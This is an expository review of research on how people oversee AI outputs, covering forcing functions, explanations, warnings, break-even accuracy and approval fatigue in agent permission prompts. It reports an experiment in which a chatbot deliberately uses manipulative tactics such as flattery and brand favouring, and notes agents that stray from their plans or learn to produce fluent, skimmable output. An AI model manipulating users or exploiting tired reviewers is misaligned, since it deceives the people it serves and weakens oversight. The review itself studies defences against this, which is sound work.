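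These specialists had to study the case whether they judged it before or after seeing the AI's answer. Judging first would add much more work for reviewers who normally skim the AI's answer and approve it, because they would have to do the work that the AI was supposed to save. An insurer could limit the extra work by hiding the AI's verdict only on a random sample of claims, or on the most expensive ones.

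The reviewer's ability is a stricter limit. Every participant in these experiments could produce some answer in a few minutes, from a list of findings or a page of text. Someone reviewing a long mathematical proof or a change to thousands of lines of code often could not have written it, or would have needed weeks to do so. Before reading, she could instead commit to something smaller, such as the tests that the new code must pass, or what a theorem should imply in a simple case she can calculate. That would apply the same principle, but the trials tested only complete judgments, so they do not show how well it would work. If she cannot do even that, her first answer would be a guess, and holding on to it could only make her less likely to accept a correct answer from the AI.

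## Forcing functions in AI interfaces and the attempts to repeat the first result

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing functions, including answering first. Later papers cite their experiment as evidence that forcing functions reduce overreliance on AI. The experiment supports this claim for only one part of the task, and total accuracy did not improve.

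### The meal experiment

In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, their task was to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that was low in carbohydrate and similar in flavour. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. In 75% of cases, it identified the right ingredient to remove. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. With a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, for example, it might overlook the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. The AI also listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could catch the error by comparing the list with the photograph and noticing that the rice was missing, which took more attention than knowledge.

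Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestions at once, with an explanation that gave the estimated carbohydrate saving and similarity of flavour, and in one version a note when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanation but changed how people reached them:

- **On demand:** the suggestion stayed hidden unless the person clicked a button to see it.
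- **Update:** the person answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** the person saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Each participant worked under two randomly chosen conditions, with 12 scored meals in each. The AI was wrong about three of the 12. The table groups the two designs that showed the explanation immediately, and separately groups the three forcing designs.

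| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong answer | – | 30% | 26% |

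When the AI was wrong, forcing functions more than tripled the share of people who removed the right ingredient (effect size 0.66) and reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points (effect size 0.36). The share who made some other mistake hardly changed, so people who stopped following the AI mostly found the right ingredient. But people who had no AI did far better, with 49% removing the right ingredient, so forcing functions undid less than half of the harm from seeing a wrong suggestion.

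The result is weaker when the whole answer is scored, including the replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of right answers from 3% to 9%, but the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% could be due to chance.

Across all the meals, people removed the right ingredient about equally often with and without forcing. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, they did so about 72% of the time with the explanation shown at once and 67% with forcing. This small loss applied to three-quarters of the meals, so it cancelled most of the gain on the meals where the AI was wrong.

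The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but they may not work equally well. On average, only about 44 people used each AI design, and each person saw only three wrong suggestions under it, so the experiment cannot show which design is best or whether each would have worked by itself. The researchers also excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. This is a reasonable way to remove people who were not trying, but careless reviewers are among the people who most need a forcing function.

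Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but did not trust or like them significantly less. Across the AI designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people may be least willing to use the designs that protect them best.

### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers expected forcing to help high scorers more, because a forcing function can give people time to think but cannot make them want to. They measured need for cognition with four questions and split the participants at the median score. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

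| | High scorers, explanation at once | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, explanation at once | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Whole answer right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

High scorers improved significantly on all three measures, and low scorers only on the first. The paper concludes that forcing benefits high scorers more and could widen the gap between the two groups. But it tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. The two groups' gains in removing the right ingredient were 21 and 17 percentage points. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could explain the difference between the groups on all three measures.

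High scorers also followed the AI's wrong choice more often than low scorers did, in both conditions. This does not fit well with the idea that people overrely on AI because they dislike thinking. But low scorers were no better at spotting the AI's errors, and they were not right more often. They agreed with the AI less often because they made more mistakes of their own, such as removing a third ingredient.

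High scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the immediate explanation, while low scorers rated the two about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who get less enjoyment from thinking might accept, and benefit from, stricter designs, but they did not test this.

### Partial explanations

The main follow-up experiments changed the task, the forcing design or both, so their results neither confirm nor refute the original finding. A direct repeat would use the same meals and the same three designs, with enough new participants to compare the designs.

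De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested a new design in two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants. They showed people only part of the AI's explanation, so that people would have to work out the rest. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), people followed wrong answers less often with a partial solution than with no explanation, and least often with the complete solution.

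This result supports partial explanations but counts against the theory behind them. If effort protected people from the AI's errors, those who had to fill in the gaps should have done better than those who got the complete solution, and they didn't. A simpler account is that a complete solution is easier to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For the flooded-kitchen claim, an AI that cited the page in the file for each piece of evidence might therefore help the reviewer more than one that made her guess its reasons.

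### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

An AI can also have a bias that is hard to see in any single case. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the wording of advice affects how much people adopt such a bias. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

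The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Without AI advice, neither detail significantly affected decisions. Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some of these participants received a recommendation to call the police or send medical help, while others saw only a flag on calls with a risk of violence.

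The biased recommendations skewed the decisions of both clinicians and non-experts. Among clinicians, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For non-experts, the figures were 1.55 and 1.72. With flags from the same biased model, neither group showed a significant disparity. When the two formats are compared directly, the published confidence intervals suggest a real difference for Muslim men, but the difference for African-American men could be due to chance.

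A flag requires nothing from the reader, so it is not a forcing function. Good advice also had less influence when it was given as a flag. Clinicians' odds of calling the police rose by a factor of 2.74 when the unbiased model recommended it, but by a factor of 1.57 when the model flagged a risk of violence. Non-experts hardly responded to the flags. The experiment measured bias and agreement with the AI, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether ignoring bad flags helped people more than ignoring good ones hurt them.

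Vejandla and colleagues (2026), writing in *Scientific Reports*, tested forcing functions with 373 participants. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, particularly among people low in need for cognition. This is consistent with the meal experiment, where forcing also seemed to help such people less, although the evidence for that difference was thin.

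The change of task may explain the failure. In the meal experiment, each wrong suggestion came with a visible clue, the missing ingredient. A biased recommendation to call the police may look reasonable for an ambiguous call, because the bias shows only across many calls. Someone who thinks harder about one call can't discover that the AI would have given different advice about a white man. A forcing function could therefore make the person think, as intended, and still fail to expose the bias.

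The null result may also reflect low statistical power. If the 373 people were divided equally among three forcing designs and one comparison group, each group would have had about 93 members. In Adam's study, 90 clinicians saw biased recommendations, and the 95% confidence interval for their bias against African-American men ran from 1.06 to 2.25, which only just excludes no bias. With groups of that size and eight decisions per person, the effect of a remedy that removed the bias entirely could easily miss statistical significance. Vejandla's result is a good reason not to rely on forcing functions against biased advice, but weak evidence that they have no effect.

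### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied the longer AI outputs that many people now review, rather than single suggestions. In their study, 214 online participants worked on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI produced a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans: a wrong step in one, a missing step in another, and irrelevant steps in the third.

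Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. One group then picked a step and identified what the AI had assumed in it, usually from a short list of options. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

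None of the three designs in the meal experiment made people consider why the AI might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the experiment that way. Their own questions come closer to doing this, so their study tested a different kind of forcing on a different task.

The paper concludes that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. Overreliance was lowest in that group and highest in the "what if" group, and these were the only two groups that differed significantly. None of the forcing groups differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". The result could mean that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance, that asking "what if" increased it, or a little of both. Underreliance did not differ significantly between the groups.

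The raw and adjusted results also conflict. In the raw results, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the group with both questions, the control group and the "what if" group. Adjusting for differences between participants and tasks reverses this order, with an accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the control group. People were less accurate on the tasks with planted errors in the raw results, but more accurate on them in the adjusted analysis. Because both patterns reverse, the most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis coded right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. If so, its results favour the assumptions question; if not, the question made people less accurate. Until somebody resolves this, the experiment doesn't show whether the question works.

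Dropout may have affected the comparison too. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started at nearly the same size. But 60 people finished the control version and only 45 finished the assumptions version. Those who stayed to answer a question about every plan may have been more patient than those who only had to click a button.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the question could help. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know how to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person returned to one step of the plan and noticed that it relied on information missing from the source document. Others went back to sources they had barely looked at. In the main experiment, participants' opinions again did not match the results. They found the two questions together more helpful than either alone, but the combination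 did not significantly reduce overreliance.

### Warnings during a conversation

A chatbot user makes many small decisions during a conversation, and a forcing function can interrupt each of them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a work presentation. At ten of the 28 turns, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery, favouring a brand or claiming to have human memories. In one case, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative it mentioned.

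A separate AI monitored the conversation. When it detected a tactic, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reconsider. Some users could dismiss this warning, while others had to type a reply before continuing. Two more groups were briefed on the tactics before the conversation, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Each group had 30 members.

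| Group | Decisions that followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that users could dismiss significantly reduced compliance compared with no help, with 13% of users choosing the worse hotel, against 50% without help. The researchers had predicted that requiring a reply would give the strongest protection, but adding that requirement to the warning had no detectable benefit.

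Although the groups were small, the results give some evidence against the required reply. Estimated compliance was higher with the reply than with the plain warning, the opposite of the intended effect. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread suggests that the reply could have increased compliance by up to about 20 percentage points or reduced it by about one. A worthwhile benefit over the plain warning is therefore unlikely, at least in this setting. The comparison between the reply version and no help is underpowered, since the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 18 points.

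Frequent interruptions may explain why requiring a reply did not help. The monitor also interrupted users at some turns where the researchers had not planned any manipulation, so the reply group had to write about 13 replies in 28 turns, about four of them to apparent false alarms. The software accepted replies of any length, so an irritated user could type a single letter and move on. A forcing function that appears once, before an important decision, might work better.

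The plain warning resembles the low-confidence label in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, which also gave people a reason to doubt a particular answer. The warning worked without making people more aware of the manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who saw the plain warning flagged about as few as those without help. However, every refusal of a steered suggestion counted as a success, even when the suggestion was harmless. The paper does not report whether the warnings also led people to reject good suggestions made without manipulation.

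A general warning may also help in some tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples by the proportion of dark and light cells. Most of them worked first with an AI that made systematic errors and then alone. A message stressing that the AI could be wrong made people less likely to adopt its bias. The doctors whom Arzy and colleagues warned about misleading details did not benefit, perhaps because they had no simple way to tell which details were misleading, whereas anyone can see whether most of the cells in a sample are dark.

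### Choosing when to apply forcing

Because forcing slows people down and makes them like the system less, Buçinca and colleagues proposed in 2021 that software should use it only in the small share of cases where it would improve the decision most. They suggested choosing these cases by the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues later built and tested a system that chooses what kind of help to give in each case (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2026).

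Participants had to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For example, someone who wants to become more flexible should do yoga or Pilates rather than running. When the simulated AI was wrong in a case like this, it recommended running and gave a true but irrelevant reason, such as that running would make the person work as hard as they could. The system showed the AI's recommendation with an explanation, the explanation alone, a button that revealed both, or nothing.

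To train the system, the researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help largely at random. They then used an algorithm to find which kind led to the most correct answers in each of 64 situations, defined by the person's need for cognition, how much they seemed to know, the type of problem, and whether the AI was right.

Two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, compared this system with others. In both, people who used it were more accurate than people who always saw the recommendation and explanation. In the larger experiment, they also did better than people who got a random mixture of help, so the benefit came from matching the help to the case, not just from varying it. Some groups outperformed the AI. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition scored 75% with the system, while the AI alone scored 71% and people alone 59%. In the second, people low in need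 for cognition scored 77%, against 73% for the AI.

The system achieved this largely by withholding the AI's advice when it was wrong, which it could do because the researchers had told it which answers were wrong. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. When there are only two options, knowing that the AI's answer is wrong reveals the right one, so the system could have given the right answer every time. The experiments show how much people gain when someone removes bad advice, but not that software can recognise bad advice well enough to remove it.

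A real system would have to decide when to hide a suggestion by estimating how likely the AI is to be wrong, and hiding good advice also makes decisions worse. In the meal experiment, seeing a wrong suggestion lowered people's chance of removing the right ingredient by about 41 percentage points compared with having no AI, while seeing a right one raised it by about 32. As a rough guide, hiding a suggestion at those rates helps only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 32 / (32 + 41), or about 44%. For hiding to help, an insurer whose AI is right 90% of the time would have to find a group of claims on which it is wrong almost half the time. For most other claims, a light prompt such as a warning would be less risky than hiding the answer.

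The training data also suggest that showing advice only on demand could reduce overreliance because some people don't look at the advice. People low in need for cognition clicked to see it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those high in it. For most low scorers, the on-demand design was much the same as having no AI. If participants in the meal experiment behaved similarly, some avoided the AI's errors because they never saw its suggestions, not because they thought about them more carefully. They would have missed its right answers as well.

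The algorithm chose different kinds of help for people high and low in need for cognition when the aim was to teach them to do the task without AI, but its choices did not differ significantly when the aim was to maximise accuracy. This suggests that an organisation concerned only with making accurate decisions today has little reason to test its reviewers for this trait, and would do better to find out where its AI tends to fail.

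The larger experiment also suggests that thinking more about an AI's advice does not always make people rely on it less when it is wrong. People low in need for cognition who saw only explanations learned more about choosing exercises than those who also saw recommendations, which suggests that they had engaged with the material, but they were also more likely to choose the wrong exercises when the AI was wrong. Every explanation was factually correct, but the ones that accompanied the AI's errors pointed to an irrelevant advantage of the worse option and left out the consideration that mattered, so people could reason carefully from them and still reach the wrong answer.

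## How large the effects are and when they carry over to AI review

An organisation choosing a remedy for its reviewers needs to know how much the remedies help on average and whether its reviewers work under conditions like those in the trials.

### The average effect

The broadest estimate comes from *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022), a meta-analysis of tools meant to improve diagnosis at work rather than to teach it. It pooled 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 medical students and professionals. About 70% of the variation between the experiments' results reflected real differences rather than chance. That share fell to 38% when the team removed three trials in which participants had trained with the tool beforehand. The other 26 gave an effect size (Hedges' *g*) of 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval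 from 0.10 to 0.29.

This effect is small by convention. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as Al Essa and colleagues assumed, it amounts to about four more correct diagnoses in every 100. A randomly chosen doctor with a tool would outscore a randomly chosen doctor without one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the tool had no effect.

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals. Because of methodological problems, they could average the results only for guided reflection, which had an effect size of 0.38 (0.23 to 0.52), or about eight more correct diagnoses in 100 on the same assumption. An earlier systematic review of 28 studies found reflection to be the most consistently successful remedy, though most of the evidence came from early-career doctors.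 The 2019 review covers studies published up to 2016, so it leaves out the Irish trial in which reflection did not help 186 students. Some trials also compared reflection with hurried first impressions, which makes reflection look more effective.

Staal's team searched for trials up to October 2021 and found no significant differences between subgroups. This is weak evidence that the tools work equally well, because dividing 26 trials into subgroups leaves few in each. Readers also can't use the meta-analysis to pick the best tool.

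For bias training, Tangen, Saeri and colleagues found a similar average effect of 0.26 (0.14 to 0.39) across 41 studies in educational settings. The outcome was how often people committed a bias, which can fall without their answers becoming more accurate, as the German car experts showed.

Part of each average effect may come from making people pay attention. In a statistics blog post, *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, Jessica (2022) suggests using the effect of a plain interruption as a baseline for judging more elaborate remedies. *Think Twice* included such a baseline, and writing down evidence was not significantly better than the interruption.

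### From written cases to hospital wards

AHRQ gives several reasons why trials may overstate what checklists do in practice. Most trials were experiments with students and residents, who have more to gain than experienced doctors. The experimenters often chose complex cases, which leave more room for improvement. They also made participants use the checklist on every case, while doctors at work use checklists inconsistently. Few trials counted the extra time, laboratory tests and scans that checklists can lead to.

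The choice of cases can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose a tool raises accuracy on hard cases from 40% to 48% and lowers it on easy ones from 95% to 94%. A trial of only hard cases would show a gain of eight percentage points. On a ward where one case in ten is hard, the gain and the loss would almost cancel out.

Garber, Lam and colleagues tested a set of remedies with real hospital patients in *An EHR-Integrated Intervention to Prevent Diagnostic Errors in Acute Care*. The remedies, built into the hospital's record system, were an algorithm that estimated each patient's risk of a diagnostic error, a questionnaire for patients about their diagnosis, and a five-step diagnostic time-out for clinicians. Doctors then reviewed 675 cases, about half from before the remedies were introduced and half from after, for diagnostic errors.

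The estimated error rate fell from 20.9% to 16.5%. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of an error were 0.84 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.47), so the data fit anything from about half the odds to almost 50% higher odds. Most of the fall was among high-risk patients, such as those who moved to intensive care, and an analysis that the researchers ran after the fact suggested fewer harmful errors in this group. But the pandemic began between the two periods, and the doctors who judged the cases had taken part in the intervention, which may have affected their judgments.

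A real improvement of four percentage points on a ward would be valuable and would match the pooled estimate, but the study was too small to establish one. Staal's team still concludes that hospitals could use such tools routinely, while asking for more large studies in clinical practice. That is reasonable advice for a cheap tool in medicine, but people who review an AI that is usually right run a greater risk of abandoning correct answers.

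### The break-even rule

The formula for total accuracy shows when that risk outweighs the benefit. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, and a remedy raises the reviewer's accuracy on the AI's wrong answers by a gain *G* and lowers it on the right ones by a loss *L*, then

change in total accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *G* − *a* × *L*

The remedy helps only if the first term is larger than the second, which happens when the AI's error rate, 1 − *a*, exceeds *L* / (*L* + *G*). A remedy with no loss therefore helps at any error rate, while one whose loss equals its gain helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

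In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people using forcing functions removed the right ingredient 19 percentage points more often when the AI was wrong, so *G* is 0.19. Judging from the paper's averages, they did so about five points less often when the AI was right, so *L* is about 0.05. The break-even error rate is then roughly 0.05 / 0.24, or 21%, slightly below the simulated AI's error rate of 25%.

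This table applies the same gain and loss to AIs with other error rates. In the last column, accepting a wrong answer counts ten times as much as rejecting a right one.

| AI's error rate | Extra right decisions per 10,000, AI wrong | Lost right decisions per 10,000, AI right | Net | Net if missed errors count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 475 | 375 | +100 | +4,375 |
| 10% | 190 | 450 | −260 | +1,450 |
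| 5% | 95 | 475 | −380 | +475 |
| 1% | 19 | 495 | −476 | −305 |

With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower total accuracy by almost four percentage points. It would still be worthwhile if a missed error did more than five times as much harm as a false alarm. If a missed error is *k* times as harmful as a false alarm, the break-even error rate becomes *L* / (*L* + *kG*), which is about 2.6% when *k* is 10.

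The 21% threshold is uncertain because the loss is a small difference between averages that the experimenters adjusted statistically and rounded. Judging by the published standard errors, the loss may have been anywhere from zero to about 12 points, and a 12-point loss would put the threshold near 40%. The threshold also depends on what counts as right. If the whole answer has to be right, including the replacement ingredient, the same calculation gives about 44%.

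Results from earlier trials give thresholds for other remedies. They are just as rough, especially the two taken from people's own diagnoses.

| Remedy | Participants | AI error rate above which accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Trainee teachers | 6%, or 22% with the adjusted loss |
| Second look | Residents, own diagnoses | 21% |
| Forcing functions | Online workers, ingredient to remove | 21% |
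| Answering first | Veterinary radiologists | 33% |
| Forcing functions | Online workers, whole answer | 44% |
| Structured reflection | Irish students, own diagnoses | About 60% |

Few organisations would keep an AI that was wrong a fifth of the time. With a more accurate AI, most of these remedies would lower total accuracy if reviewers applied them to every answer. An organisation could still justify a remedy by using it only where the AI is often wrong, because the effect on accuracy depends on the AI's error rate in those cases. It could also make false alarms less harmful. If an insurer sends every rejected recommendation to a second reviewer instead of treating the rejection as final, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a colleague's time but no longer produces a wrong decision.

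### Reviewers who know less than the AI

The gain on wrong answers depends on whether the reviewer can recognise them. In the meal experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that copying it every time would have improved their results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that such gaps are common in this research. They add that in such cases explanations may raise accuracy only by making people trust the AI more.

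A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if she does not make the final decision. Suppose an AI judges 95% of claims correctly and a reviewer working alone judges 80% correctly, each claim has two possible outcomes, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 claims they would disagree on 230, and the AI would be right in 190 of these and the reviewer in 40. If she always overruled the AI, accuracy would fall from 95% to 80%. If she sent the disagreements to an expert who settled them correctly, accuracy would rise to 99%, because the only errors left would be the ten that she and the AI shared.

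The expert would have to examine almost a quarter of the claims. People and AIs also probably share more errors than in this example, since some claims are hard for both. But the example shows why a remedy can be worthwhile even when the reviewer's judgment is worse than the AI's. The remedy works only if the reviewer answers before seeing the AI's verdict.

Reviewers may not know when they can't verify an AI's answer. In a small pilot, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), about 86% of participants thought they could verify an AI's answers to simple problems, and 68% thought they could for difficult ones. These are self-ratings, and actual ability may fall more steeply as problems get harder.

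Reviewers' knowledge may also decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who oversee AI lose the skills they need for overseeing it because they no longer practise the work. It recommends that reviewers regularly do the task without AI. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence on AI comes from users' own accounts and early studies, so the size of this decline is unknown, and hour-long trials cannot detect it.

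### The cost of checking

A reviewer who could find an error may still decide that looking for it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice of this kind. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. A check is worth making if

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

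Suppose a wrong decision on a claim costs $500 and a check finds 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong on 5% of claims, the check saves an average of $20 per claim, which justifies spending $10 on ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If the AI is wrong on 1% of claims, the check saves only $4 per claim, so it would have to take less than four minutes to be worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall, so participants could catch the error by following the line.

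The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, which took the most effort to solve alone, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. When the AI gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), which took much more work to follow, people accepted its errors about as often as with no explanation.

Two further experiments tested the extremes of effort and reward. In one, the highlighted route turned blue after it went through a wall. Participants never accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. In the other, raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced overreliance. People therefore rely on an AI less when checking is easy or when they have more to gain from being right.

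This suggests that making an answer easier to check may achieve more, and annoy people less, than making it harder to accept quickly, as most forcing functions do. The complete solutions that worked better than partial ones in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* were fairly quick to check, since they showed the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a tool that helped people verify data analyses by breaking them into separate goals and assumptions.

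Mazes are an unusually favourable case, however, because every wrong answer showed a line going through a wall, which anyone can see. An AI's reasons for refusing a claim may be easy to read and true, yet omit the plumber's invoice. In Buçinca's later exercise experiments, such explanations misled people. Checking has to be easy in the sense that people can quickly tell a wrong answer from a right one.

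*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study by Gu and colleagues of 22 analysts who verified data analyses by an AI. The analysts first checked what the AI had done. When something looked wrong, they checked whether the result made sense. This kind of review could miss a false result if the procedure was sensible.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to managing AI programs that write software, says that verification "must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance". No check can literally meet this standard, because clicking "approve" takes almost no effort. An organisation can make checking easier and increase the reward for finding errors. It also has to make sure the reward goes to the reviewer, because the reviewer does the work while the insurer bears the loss. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing targets for how much work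 is approved and keeping anyone who benefits from approval out of the review.

### Rare errors and approval fatigue

The same calculation predicts that people will check less as the AI improves, because each check is less likely to find an error. Most of the experiments could not show this because the AI was wrong in 20% of the mazes, 25% of the meals and half of the classroom scenarios, so participants met errors regularly and may have stayed alert. The trials also don't show how people respond to a forcing function after seeing it a thousand times. In the meal experiment, each person saw one on a few dozen meals at most.

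Programmers who use AI agents offer some evidence about long exposure. Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's AI writes and runs code on the user's computer, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts before the company made automatic review the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026.

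Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so a high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax's account of the data, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

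Fatigue seems to explain only a small part of the failure. If the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have caught about 180 dangerous commands instead of 143. They were already missing more than 80% of dangerous commands before they had time to tire, perhaps because they could not tell them from safe ones or expected the prompts to be harmless. Breaks and shorter sessions would help with the decline but would not raise the low initial detection rate.

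The comparison also favours the classifier, because one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic reports that automatic review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since its business customers who use automatic review complete about 25% more code changes. Even so, the gap between 14% and 89% is too large to dismiss.

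Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but about 3% of its permission prompts. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. Plans also give people more to disagree with, so the difference does not reflect attention alone. But it suggests that reviewers engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones. A forcing function on every small approval would become another prompt to click through, as the written replies in the chatbot experiment probably did.

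When real errors are rare, an organisation can add artificial ones. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and treating missed ones as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. For an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, adding about 42 faulty cases to every 1,000 would raise the error rate that reviewers see to 5% and give them roughly 4% more work. The organisation could also measure how many errors reviewers catch, which few organisations know. The planted errors would need to resemble the AI's real ones, because reviewers could otherwise learn to spot only the fakes.

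Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviewers who approve as much as before in less time, or who disagree with the AI less and less. Either pattern could mean attention is fading, but it could equally mean the AI has improved or the reviewer has become faster. Planted errors can help distinguish these explanations. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know their speed is being measured may also simply leave a file open for longer.

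### More output than anyone can read

Even a short check takes a lot of time when reviewers repeat it for every change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a report that the payment company Stripe's agents produce more than 1,300 proposed code changes each week. If a careful review took 30 minutes, reviewing them all would occupy about 16 people full time. Adding six minutes of structured reflection to each review would require about three more.

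*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a theoretical model of how human effort changes as AI produces more work. For routine work that software can check automatically, such as a simple bug fix with good tests, human effort stays about the same however much the AI produces. For routine work that only a person can check, such as a standard report, effort grows in proportion to the output. A remedy that doubles the time per review therefore doubles the total time spent reviewing. Automatic tests reduce that time, but somebody still has to decide what a correct result would be, and for novel work the effort this takes also grows with the amount of work.

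Agents also make each review longer. Mitchell and colleagues note that an overseer may have to follow an agent's reasoning, its plan, the tools it used and its exchanges with other programs, all produced faster than a person can read. They cite research in which experienced developers coped by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are sensible ways to save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error. Asking the developers to reflect on the plan would not reveal either problem.

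Poor reviews may also affect later versions of the AI. If a developer trains a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the system may learn to produce more output like that. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a possible feedback loop but have not measured it.

Their main proposals for large volumes reduce the number of decisions that reach a person. Software checks whatever needs no judgment, and the organisation sets limits within which the agent can act without approval. The agent completes a whole unit of work before presenting it, so the reviewer can judge related changes together. This would leave time for structured reflection or an independent first answer on the remaining decisions. Reviewing completed work suits actions that someone can undo. A reviewer has to approve steps such as sending a payment or deleting a customer's records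 individually, before the agent takes them, because it is too late to reject them once the whole batch is complete.
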